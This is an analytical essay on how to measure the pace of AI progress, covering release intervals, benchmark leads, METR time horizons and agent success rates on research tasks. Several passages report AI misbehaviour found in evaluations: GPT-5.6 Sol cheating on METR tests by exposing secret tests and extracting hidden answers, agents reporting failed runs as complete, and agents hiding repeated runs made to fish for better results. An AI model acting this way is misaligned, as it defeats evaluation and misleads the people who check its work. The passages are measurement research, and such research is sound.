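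Google's current range is even harder to count, because Gemini 4 could reasonably be treated as one release or as four. On November 23, Google added Gemini 4 Neon to a series that already included Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon. Willison (2026) finds the pricing of the line-up confusing.

### Intervals across several companies

Pooled intervals are much shorter, and they can shrink even if no company speeds up. Release rates add together, so if companies release a model every T₁, T₂, … days on average, the pooled interval is

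pooled interval = 1 / (1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + …)

Five companies that each release a model every 60 days together release one every 12 days on average. If two more companies join at the same rate, the average interval across all seven falls to 8.6 days, although each company still releases a model only every 60 days.

With two such companies at the start instead of five, the pooled interval would fall from 30 days to 8.6, a 3.5-fold drop. Far more companies were competing in 2026 than in 2023, so the pooled interval would have fallen even if no company had sped up its releases.

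The median gap, unlike the average, also depends on how releases cluster. If releases happen at random times, the median gap is about 70% of the average, because a few long gaps raise the average. Same-day releases by competitors can lower the median further, because each pair adds a gap of zero days without adding a model. Anthropic and OpenAI released models on the same day on February 5 and September 22, 2026.

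The choice of which models to count can affect the average release interval more than the trend over time does. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a machine-written report, counts every public language model that a release tracker lists for ten companies. On that count, the average gap fell from 17.4 days in 2023 to 6.6 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2025. The report also averages the last five gaps between models that took first place on one benchmark index. This figure fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later, but had risen to 28 by July 2026, even though models overall came out more often in 2026 than before.

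Broader definitions of a release give even shorter gaps. LM Market Cap's *AI Model Release Tracker* includes variants as small as "GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal". It counts 32 OpenAI releases in 180 days and gives an average gap of four days, though 180 divided by 32 is 5.6. The same page shows 37 releases across the industry in 30 days, 30% fewer than in the previous 30 days, but this doesn't mean that research slowed by 30%. In *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?*, the investor Tunguz counts two new models every three days.

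In *The Release Clock*, Segreto imagines the industry reaching one release a day around 2029 if the trend continues. The industry has already reached that rate by LM Market Cap's rule. Sixty companies that each released a model every 60 days would also average one a day, even if their research was progressing slowly.

### Time at the top

A stricter measure counts only models that beat all earlier ones. Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its capability index at each date. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. The next 17 leaders, up to June 2026, stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

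Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, wrote that GPT-4 had been the undisputed best model for over a year before four companies released models near or above its level within four weeks. Since then, the median has reflected a market with several strong competitors. By October 2026, Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, had counted twenty leaders since GPT-4, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

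A company can end its own model's lead by releasing a better one, so a short lead doesn't necessarily mean that a competitor has caught up. By Epoch AI's count, o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released the full o1. The length of a lead also depends on which date counts as the release. Epoch AI ends GPT-4's lead on February 29, 2024, apparently using the date in Claude 3 Opus's version name, but Anthropic released that model on March 4. For o1, Epoch AI uses the date of the December 17 version, although OpenAI introduced the model on December 5.

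Epoch AI counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader. In its June 2026 data, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Fable 5 scored 161.00. With another 0.3 points, Fable 5 would have ended GPT-5.5 Pro's lead after 47 days. In another version of the same index, Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159.35. That is 1.94 points lower, more than six times the gap between the two models. Several leads would last longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

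People who use the models may disagree with an index about which is best. In Willison's account, the lead passed in November 2025 from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.1, then to Gemini 3, GPT-5.1 Codex Max and finally Opus 4.5, which kept it for the next couple of months. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3 Pro took the lead that month, but GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 never did.

### Mollick's argument about self-improvement

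Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, argued on June 19, 2026 that if AI can improve itself even slightly, the companies with the best AI should release models and products faster. He thought this was happening at Anthropic and OpenAI but nowhere else. His claim requires much less than full recursive self-improvement, since agents could help a company finish its next model sooner while people still run every project. Anthropic defines full recursive self-improvement as an AI system autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and says nobody has reached it.

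The next day, SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tested the claim by counting major releases at five companies. The last column covers the four quarters ending in June 2026.

| Company | Releases since early 2023 | Releases in the last year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 11 | 5 |
| Google | 8 | 4 |
| Meta | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 5 | 2 |

SwiftAlerts concludes that Anthropic has roughly tripled its yearly release rate and OpenAI has more than doubled its own, while the other three have not sped up. The contrast is less clear for Google, which SwiftAlerts says "sprinted" in the second quarter of 2026, so its group depended on a few weeks of releases. The count of zero for Meta is wrong. SwiftAlerts says that Meta had released no frontier model since Llama 4 in April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, with a score close to that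 of Gemini 3.1 Pro. SwiftAlerts seems to have looked only for models named Llama, a name Meta had dropped.

Each company also releases few models, so an apparent speed-up could be due to chance. If a company released eight models over two years, at random moments and a constant average rate, six or more would fall in the second year about 14% of the time. Real releases are more evenly spaced, so chance would produce this result less often, but it is still hard to rule out for any one company.

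Even if the two companies did speed up, causes other than self-improvement could produce the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, puts revenue growth at about tenfold a year for Anthropic and three- to fourfold for OpenAI, and more revenue buys more compute. A company with three times as many people can also develop several models in parallel. Its releases would then come closer together even if each project took as long as before, which is the pooling error inside a single company. SwiftAlerts points out that prominent researchers were moving to the two companies that already released models fastest, which would also widen the gap.

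Money alone can't explain the differences between companies. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that five companies have been able to spend billions on a leading model, but three of them have little to show for it. It blames Meta's difficulties on dysfunction and changes of leadership. If good management made the other two companies faster, it would also have helped them use agents well, so it is difficult to separate the effect of management from that of agents.

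Arun Chandrasekaran, a Gartner analyst whom Sullivan quotes, says that companies also time releases to protect market share, win business customers and shape investors' expectations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share sales may strengthen that last motive. Sullivan also cites an IDC analyst who credits a better understanding of what customers want, along with competition from open models.

If Mollick's test were reliable, a longer release interval would be evidence that AI had slowed research down. OpenAI's interval lengthened slightly in the second half of 2026, in the same months that its agents began to run for more hours than its researchers worked. That is weak evidence that the agents slowed OpenAI down, and a slightly shorter interval would have been equally weak evidence that they sped it up. How companies use their models is more direct evidence. Anthropic says that in August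 Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work and contributed to more than 90%.

### The gain in each release

A release interval says nothing about pace until someone combines it with the size of the improvement:

pace = gain per release / interval between releases

A company gains about 12 points a year whether it releases a model every 120 days that scores four points higher than the last, or one every 60 days that scores two points higher.

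This is close to what happened at OpenAI. The next table uses Epoch AI's scores for the models in the first table.

| Models compared | Releases after the first | Average interval | Average gain | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 to GPT-5 | 2 | 117 days | 3.6 points | 11 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 4 | 65 days | 2.2 points | 12 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 4 | 68 days | 1.9 points | 10 |
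| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 | 4 | 49 days | 2.8 points | 21 |

OpenAI's release interval fell by 44% and its gain per release by 41%, so its pace hardly changed. Anthropic's interval fell by only 28%, but each release brought a bigger gain, so its pace roughly doubled. Judged by release dates alone, OpenAI would seem to have sped up more. The scores are too uncertain for the difference between 11 and 12 points to mean much, and the first and last models in each row were chosen after the fact, but the contrast between the two companies is large.

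The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes a similar pattern across the industry, in which the leading model changes more often but new leaders bring smaller improvements than GPT-4 and the first reasoning models did.

Single releases are a poor guide to the pace of research. GPT-5.1 came 98 days after GPT-5 and scored 0.2 points lower. GPT-5.2 came 28 days later and scored 3.9 points higher. Much of the work behind GPT-5.2 was probably already under way when GPT-5.1 came out, so these scores don't show that OpenAI's research stood still for three months and then progressed at 51 points a year.

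### When research finishes and when customers get the model

A model's release date is the date its training finished plus a delay for safety tests, product work and business decisions. For two successive models,

release interval = training interval + change in the delay

The delay between finishing a model and releasing it affects the interval between releases only when the delay changes. If a company finishes a model every 60 days but shortens the delay by 20 days each time, it releases one every 40 days until it can't shorten the delay any further, even though its research has not sped up.

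These delays vary widely. OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024 and released it 117 days later. It was using Astra internally by early August 2026, about a month before most customers could. Outside testing takes some of the time. METR evaluates some models before their release, and published its summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026 and for Opus 5.5 on September 22, the day Anthropic released it. A company could change its release interval by cutting or adding such tests.

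Staged access makes it unclear which release date to use. The blogger thezvi reported in *AI #162* that a leak at the start of April 2026 revealed Anthropic was keeping Mythos for internal use. On April 7 the company gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations. According to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more on Anthropic's own index than Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Nine days later, Anthropic made Opus 4.7 generally available, and it scored only 0.8 points more than Opus 4.6 on Epoch AI's index. The two indices are not directly comparable, but the publicly released models clearly did not reflect most of the progress Anthropic had made by April.

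Early access to a model can also affect the next round of research. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex, as saying that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release. He said it raised productivity so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was talking about products and has an interest in praising his company's model, but the point also applies to research. A company that keeps a model to itself may be speeding up while its release interval gets longer.

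Outsiders mostly have to guess which models companies have not yet released. In August 2026, Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* reported a theory from the analyst Dylan Patel that Anthropic had already trained a "Mythos 2" and was using it to train a third version. Others were using numerology to try to predict Astra's release date.

METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic replaced some of this guesswork with dates. According to The Indian Express, it identified three unreleased models:

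| Name in METR's assessment | Training completed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Model 2 | July |
| Model 3 | August–September |
| Model 4 | September–October |

Model 2 was still unreleased when METR published its assessment on November 5, at least 97 days after training finished. That is about twice Anthropic's average release interval in the first half of the year. Anthropic finished the three models very roughly one to two months apart, but without the models' scores, these intervals are no better than release intervals as a measure of pace. Some of the models may have been experiments that Anthropic never meant to sell, and it could release others later under different names.

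Including unreleased models can change whether progress appears to have sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. The scores of the unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend, but those models had no release dates, so release intervals don't include them.

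## How often agents complete their tasks

The share of tasks that agents complete shows directly what a model can do, unlike release dates and prices. When the tasks are pieces of AI research, it is also evidence of how much the models can help build their successors. But a success rate means little without a measure of how hard the tasks are. An agent that completes 90% of one-minute tasks may be much less capable than one that completes 30% of day-long tasks.

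### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
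2. An agent attempts each task six times. Software scores every attempt as a pass or a fail, and people review attempts that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

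The curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks six times each:

| Length of task for a person | Passes out of six |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 |
| 4 hours | 3 |
| 16 hours | 1 |

With h = 4 hours and β = 1.16, the curve passes through all three results. The agent's 50% horizon is 4 hours, and its 80% horizon is about 73 minutes.

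If a reviewer reclassifies two of the failed attempts at the 16-hour task as passes, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter. The 50% horizon rises to about 10 hours. The 80% horizon falls to 44 minutes, even though the agent did better on one task and no worse on the others. METR uses far more tasks, so a single task normally matters much less, but the same thing can happen when an agent's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks.

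A 4-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours. Agents usually finish several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, the model always passed about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who had never seen the project before. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer, and someone who knew the code well would be quicker.

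### From minutes to a working day

In January 2026, METR expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. It compared how quickly the 50% horizon doubled with the old tasks and the new:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
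| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.

Growth is faster in the more recent periods with either set of tasks, which suggests acceleration, but the recent figures depend on few models. Changing the tasks alone also shortened the measured doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. With the new tasks, the measured horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

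The horizon has nonetheless grown enormously:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
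| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

The horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 in just under three years, doubling every 138 days. The first four rows are the January estimates. The figure for Opus 4.6 is from after March, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to a fifth. No plausible error of this kind could explain a 200-fold rise.

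### Too few long tasks

METR could give only a lower limit for Mythos Preview. In May 2026 it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

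Longer tasks are expensive to add because people have to complete them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people do each task would take 3,200 hours in total, which could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design. Going from 16 to 32 hours is one doubling, which would extend the test's range by about four months on the trend since 2023.

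When few tasks are hard enough to make an agent fail, the estimate depends more on the method of analysis. METR tried reasonable alternatives on Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Counting every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a pass | 9 hours |
| Leaving out tasks that anyone can read online | 7.2 hours |
| Adjusting for random error in the human times | 7.6 hours |
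| Leaving out the public tasks and adjusting for error | 5.3 hours |

In the second row, improving the agent's record on easy tasks lowers its 50% horizon by a quarter. The agent sometimes fails very easy tasks, so the fitted curve has to be fairly flat, which keeps it above 50% for longer. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and the 80% horizon almost doubles.

The drop in the third row comes almost entirely from a few machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

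The times people take to complete a task also vary widely. METR calculates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of its estimates of task length fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are therefore more likely to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. But METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting those failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

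ErnestScribbler also found that these errors hardly affect the trend. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that stretches every task's length by the same factor cancels out when one model is compared with another. One possible exception, which he could not test, is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then look too short relative to the others, and the horizon would have grown faster than reported.

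### Cheating and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, how cheating was scored mattered more than any of these. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its intermediate submissions. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
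|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

Each rule depends on a doubtful assumption. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success exaggerates its ability. But it might have solved the task honestly if it had not found the shortcut, so counting a failure may understate its ability. METR does not endorse any of the three numbers. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-run trend that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, so the time horizon contributed little to METR's conclusion.

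METR points out that how often a model cheats also depends on the wording of the task and the instructions around it. Changing those instructions could therefore shift the horizon by a large factor even if the model's ability stayed the same.

### METR's November update

METR published a new set of tests on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. They added some tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set and others that are more open-ended.

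According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

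This makes the original horizon a less complete measure over time. METR chose tasks that software could score, and companies find those tasks the easiest to train models on. If companies improve models mainly by training on such tasks, the horizon will keep growing faster than the models' ability to do the rest of a researcher's job.

Witkin's main objection in *Against the METR graph* is this lack of realism. METR's tasks involve no other people or agents, they rarely require careful use of a limited resource, and mistakes in them seldom have serious consequences. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. METR acknowledges the differences, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it only has to pass a set of tests. The lack of realism is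 a strong reason not to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do a day and a half of someone's job, but it is a weaker objection to the trend, because METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points.

Naam also disputes the trend in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work, and that the gap is widening. He finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. His evidence is closer to what people want to know, but success rates on real work also have problems.

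### Success on researchers' own tasks

OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether its coding agents succeeded at tasks from its researchers, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person. From January to July 2026, success rates generally rose in several groups. In the last six months, however, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

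In the same September post, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern" on schedule. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The interventions show that agents still needed people's attention on tasks much shorter than a few days, which is consistent with the announcement because the definition allows for human direction.

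Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks its staff assigned reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had crashed tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text describing the problem. In about two hours, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible and confirmed a fix, work that would normally have taken two to three days.

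The two companies define success differently. Anthropic counts a session as a success only if Claude clearly succeeded without needing correction, while OpenAI's successes include tasks in which someone stepped in. If agents succeeded on 60% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks and people intervened in 55% of those successes, only 27% of the tasks would succeed without help. An intervention may be a new idea rather than a correction, so Anthropic's rule might give a figure between 27% and 60%.

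#### Uncertain outcomes

OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier could not determine. If 50 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported success rate is 50 out of 70, or 71%. The true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. The reported rate could also rise without the agents improving, if more failures became hard to classify. OpenAI does not report how many tasks it excluded.

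Tasks with a clear outcome are probably unusual as well. Checking whether a program runs is quick, but finding out whether an agent chose a sensible experiment may take months. Excluding tasks without a clear outcome would then remove much of the work on which agents are weakest.

#### AI judges

Both companies use a model to judge whether a task succeeded, and Anthropic uses Claude to judge Claude. A judge that reads only the transcript can miss a fault that the user finds later. It can also mistake a user who has given up for one who is satisfied. Agents make judging harder by overstating how well they did. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research agents, describes a study in which 641 of 849 failed runs (75.5%) ended with a message that the work was complete.

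If a judge's bias stays the same over time, its ratings could still show a real trend, as with staff surveys of uplift. But the bias may change, because a company may replace its judge with a better model and agents may learn to write reports that satisfy judges. Anthropic partly addresses this concern by reporting that its staff also correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago. This measures what people did, though people who trust an agent more may also check it less.

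#### A changing mix of tasks

People give an agent harder tasks as it improves, so its overall success rate can hide its progress. Suppose success on easy tasks rises from 90% to 95% and on hard tasks from 30% to 50%, while hard tasks grow from 20% to 60% of the total. The overall success rate falls from 78% to 68%, although the agent has improved at both kinds of task.

OpenAI and Anthropic reduce this problem by reporting each level of difficulty separately. The mix of tasks can still change within a level, because a task that takes a person six hours may be a routine chore or a puzzling bug. The mix can also shift toward tasks that suit the agents, as people learn what their agents do well and assign only those tasks. The slow growth Naam describes at OpenAI could therefore reflect weak agents or ambitious researchers, and the rise of 50 points in six months at Anthropic could be partly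 due to better-chosen tasks. The mix alone is unlikely to explain a rise that large, but the exact number deserves little weight.

Models did less well in an outside test on ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two models at the top of its capability index.

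### Fixed tests inside Anthropic

A company can avoid the effect of a changing mix of tasks by giving every model the same task. With each release, Anthropic asks the new Claude model to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without changing what the code computes. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

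The comparison between models is good because the starting code and the goal stay the same. The size of the speed-up is much less informative. Anthropic warns that it depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. Opus 4.8 gained only 1.5% in the NanoGPT speedrun, where volunteers had already been improving the code for almost two years.

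Anthropic has also tested agents on the AI safety research problem of using a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Scores run from 0%, the weak model's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. A team of Claude agents reached 97%, with 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing.

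The agents devised all the experiments themselves, so they did more than tune someone else's code. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. The agents also worked far more hours than the two researchers. The result is good evidence that agents can search widely for ways to raise a score, but weaker evidence that raising this score solved the original problem.

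### Choosing the next step

Research also requires people to decide what to try next. Anthropic looked for moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed models the session up to that point and asked each what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then chose between the model's suggestion and what the person had done. It chose Opus 4.5's suggestion in 51% of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64%.

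There were 129 such moments, so each percentage has a standard error of about four points. The 13-point rise is probably real, but its true size could easily be several points smaller or larger.

The 64% win rate is much less impressive than it sounds, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the person had made a poor choice. When it repeated the test on 127 moments in which the person's next move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two samples represent all the decisions in a session, a model with these win rates would beat the researcher more than half the time only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor, and few researchers do that badly. The test does suggest that a model could be useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when to ignore it.

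### Rediscovering a published method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested whether agents could carry out a whole project. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a better way to train a model after its first phase of training. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

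On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and at equal training time the part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15%. Sol's gain also seems to have come from copying methods it had already learned. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both agents made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. The best of ten runs of a useless method will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean by luck alone. Fable 5 wrote in its working that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report. Sol left them out of its report. A company that counted either project as a success because the agent said so would have been wrong, and people had to check carefully to find that out.

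Newer models that already knew about SDPO did better, but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method, without crediting the source of the idea. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So the agents had trouble making the idea work even when they knew it.

Epoch AI's test used only one paper, and Epoch AI chose a human success, just as Anthropic chose moments of human failure. The test therefore makes people look better than a fair comparison would. Many researchers with the same budget would presumably fail to invent something as good as SDPO. People often fail even at easier tasks. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that on PaperBench, which asks for replications of machine-learning papers from scratch, people scored 41% on a set of papers where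 the best agent of early 2025 scored 27%. Epoch AI's test would be more informative if several researchers had attempted it under the same conditions.

### Papers graded by the original authors

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent had no score to raise. It had six days, $3,000 for running the model, chips for experiments, and internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

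The reviewers confidently rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas were close to those of the human authors. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, then presented the resulting failures as important findings. They abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also spent less than half of their budget for running the model, although the instructions encouraged them to use it.

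Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to get reviews from other AI tools. These tools never recommended acceptance, and they found many of the faults that Kirgis and colleagues later listed. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of designing better experiments. The tools' ability to recognise poor work gives some support to the use of AI judges. The agents' response suggests that their weakness was in deciding what to do about criticism.

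The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Blind review would have removed that bias but made the outcome depend heavily on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the results implied that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. With two papers and scores this low, the study can't support a precise success rate. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result probably doesn't depend on one company's model.

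Neither project made real progress on its question, although the code worked and the experiments ran. A log of the six days would contain many completed tasks, and much of what these agents did would have counted as success by the companies' measures.

### What a completed task is worth

Success rates still add something important to figures for cost and activity. The hours that agents run, for example, count failed attempts and successful ones equally. If someone has to check every result and redo the failures by hand, the expected cost of a task is

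cost = agent's attempt + checking + (1 − p) × cost of doing it by hand

where p is the success rate. Suppose a task takes a person six hours at $150 an hour, an attempt costs $50, and checking takes an hour.

| Success rate | Expected cost | Saving compared with $900 by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | $866 | 4% |
| 50% | $650 | 28% |
| 76% | $416 | 54% |

The first and last rows use Anthropic's success rates on open-ended tasks in late 2025 and May 2026. Below a 22% success rate, using the agent would take more effort than doing the task without it. A steady rise in success can therefore produce a sudden rise in use, as more kinds of task pass the point where checking an agent's work takes less effort than doing it. The formula also shows why misleading reports create extra work. People could skip some of the checking if they could trust agents to admit failure.

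Small improvements in an agent's success rate at each step matter more when a project has many steps. If a project needs 20 steps to go right and nobody can repair a failure, an agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time finishes 12% of projects. At 99% it finishes 82%. In practice people and agents do repair failures, so the effect is weaker, but an agent can still finish many more projects even when its success rate per step seems to be levelling off near 100%.

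A success rate covers only what happens after someone assigns a task, so it doesn't measure whether the task was worth doing. It also gives equal weight to a result that changes the next model and one that everyone forgets. Anthropic accepts that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals. But it argues that this may not slow progress much, because most advances in AI come from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. It also argues that judgement might be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

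The rise from 51% to 64% in choosing next steps fits that argument. The SDPO experiment is evidence against its first part, at least for the models of mid-2026. SDPO is an incremental improvement to an existing training method, much like the advances Anthropic describes. The agents had a clear goal and a score that a program could measure, so they had little need to choose a problem, but they still fell far short.

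## Growth in capability per year as a check on the other indicators

If agents, bigger budgets and more experiments are speeding up AI research, new models should improve on old ones faster than they used to. The yearly rise in a capability index is therefore a check on the other indicators. It reflects all of a company's research, including work that nobody counts, and activity that leads nowhere doesn't increase it.

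### Finding a change of pace

To measure the growth rate, analysts usually take the models that beat all earlier ones when they came out, and fit a straight line to their scores:

score = a + b × t

Here t is time in years and b is the number of points gained each year. If a second line fits the later models better, analysts can compare the two slopes, and a steeper second slope means acceleration. The second line can also be higher but no steeper, because one unusually good model can lift scores by a few points without making the next improvement come sooner. With only a few models, such a jump is hard to distinguish from acceleration.

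Epoch AI fits one line to ten record-setting models from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, none of them trained to reason, and another to 13 reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the reasoning models gained 14. On the day OpenAI released o1-mini, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning models' rate.

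Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well different curves predict scores that weren't used to fit them. It fits eight kinds of curve to the early data, measures their errors over the following six months, then adds another model to the data and repeats the test. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, on METR's time horizon and on a combined index of mathematics tests. Several other accelerating curves did almost as well, so the results are good evidence of acceleration but don't show how large it was.

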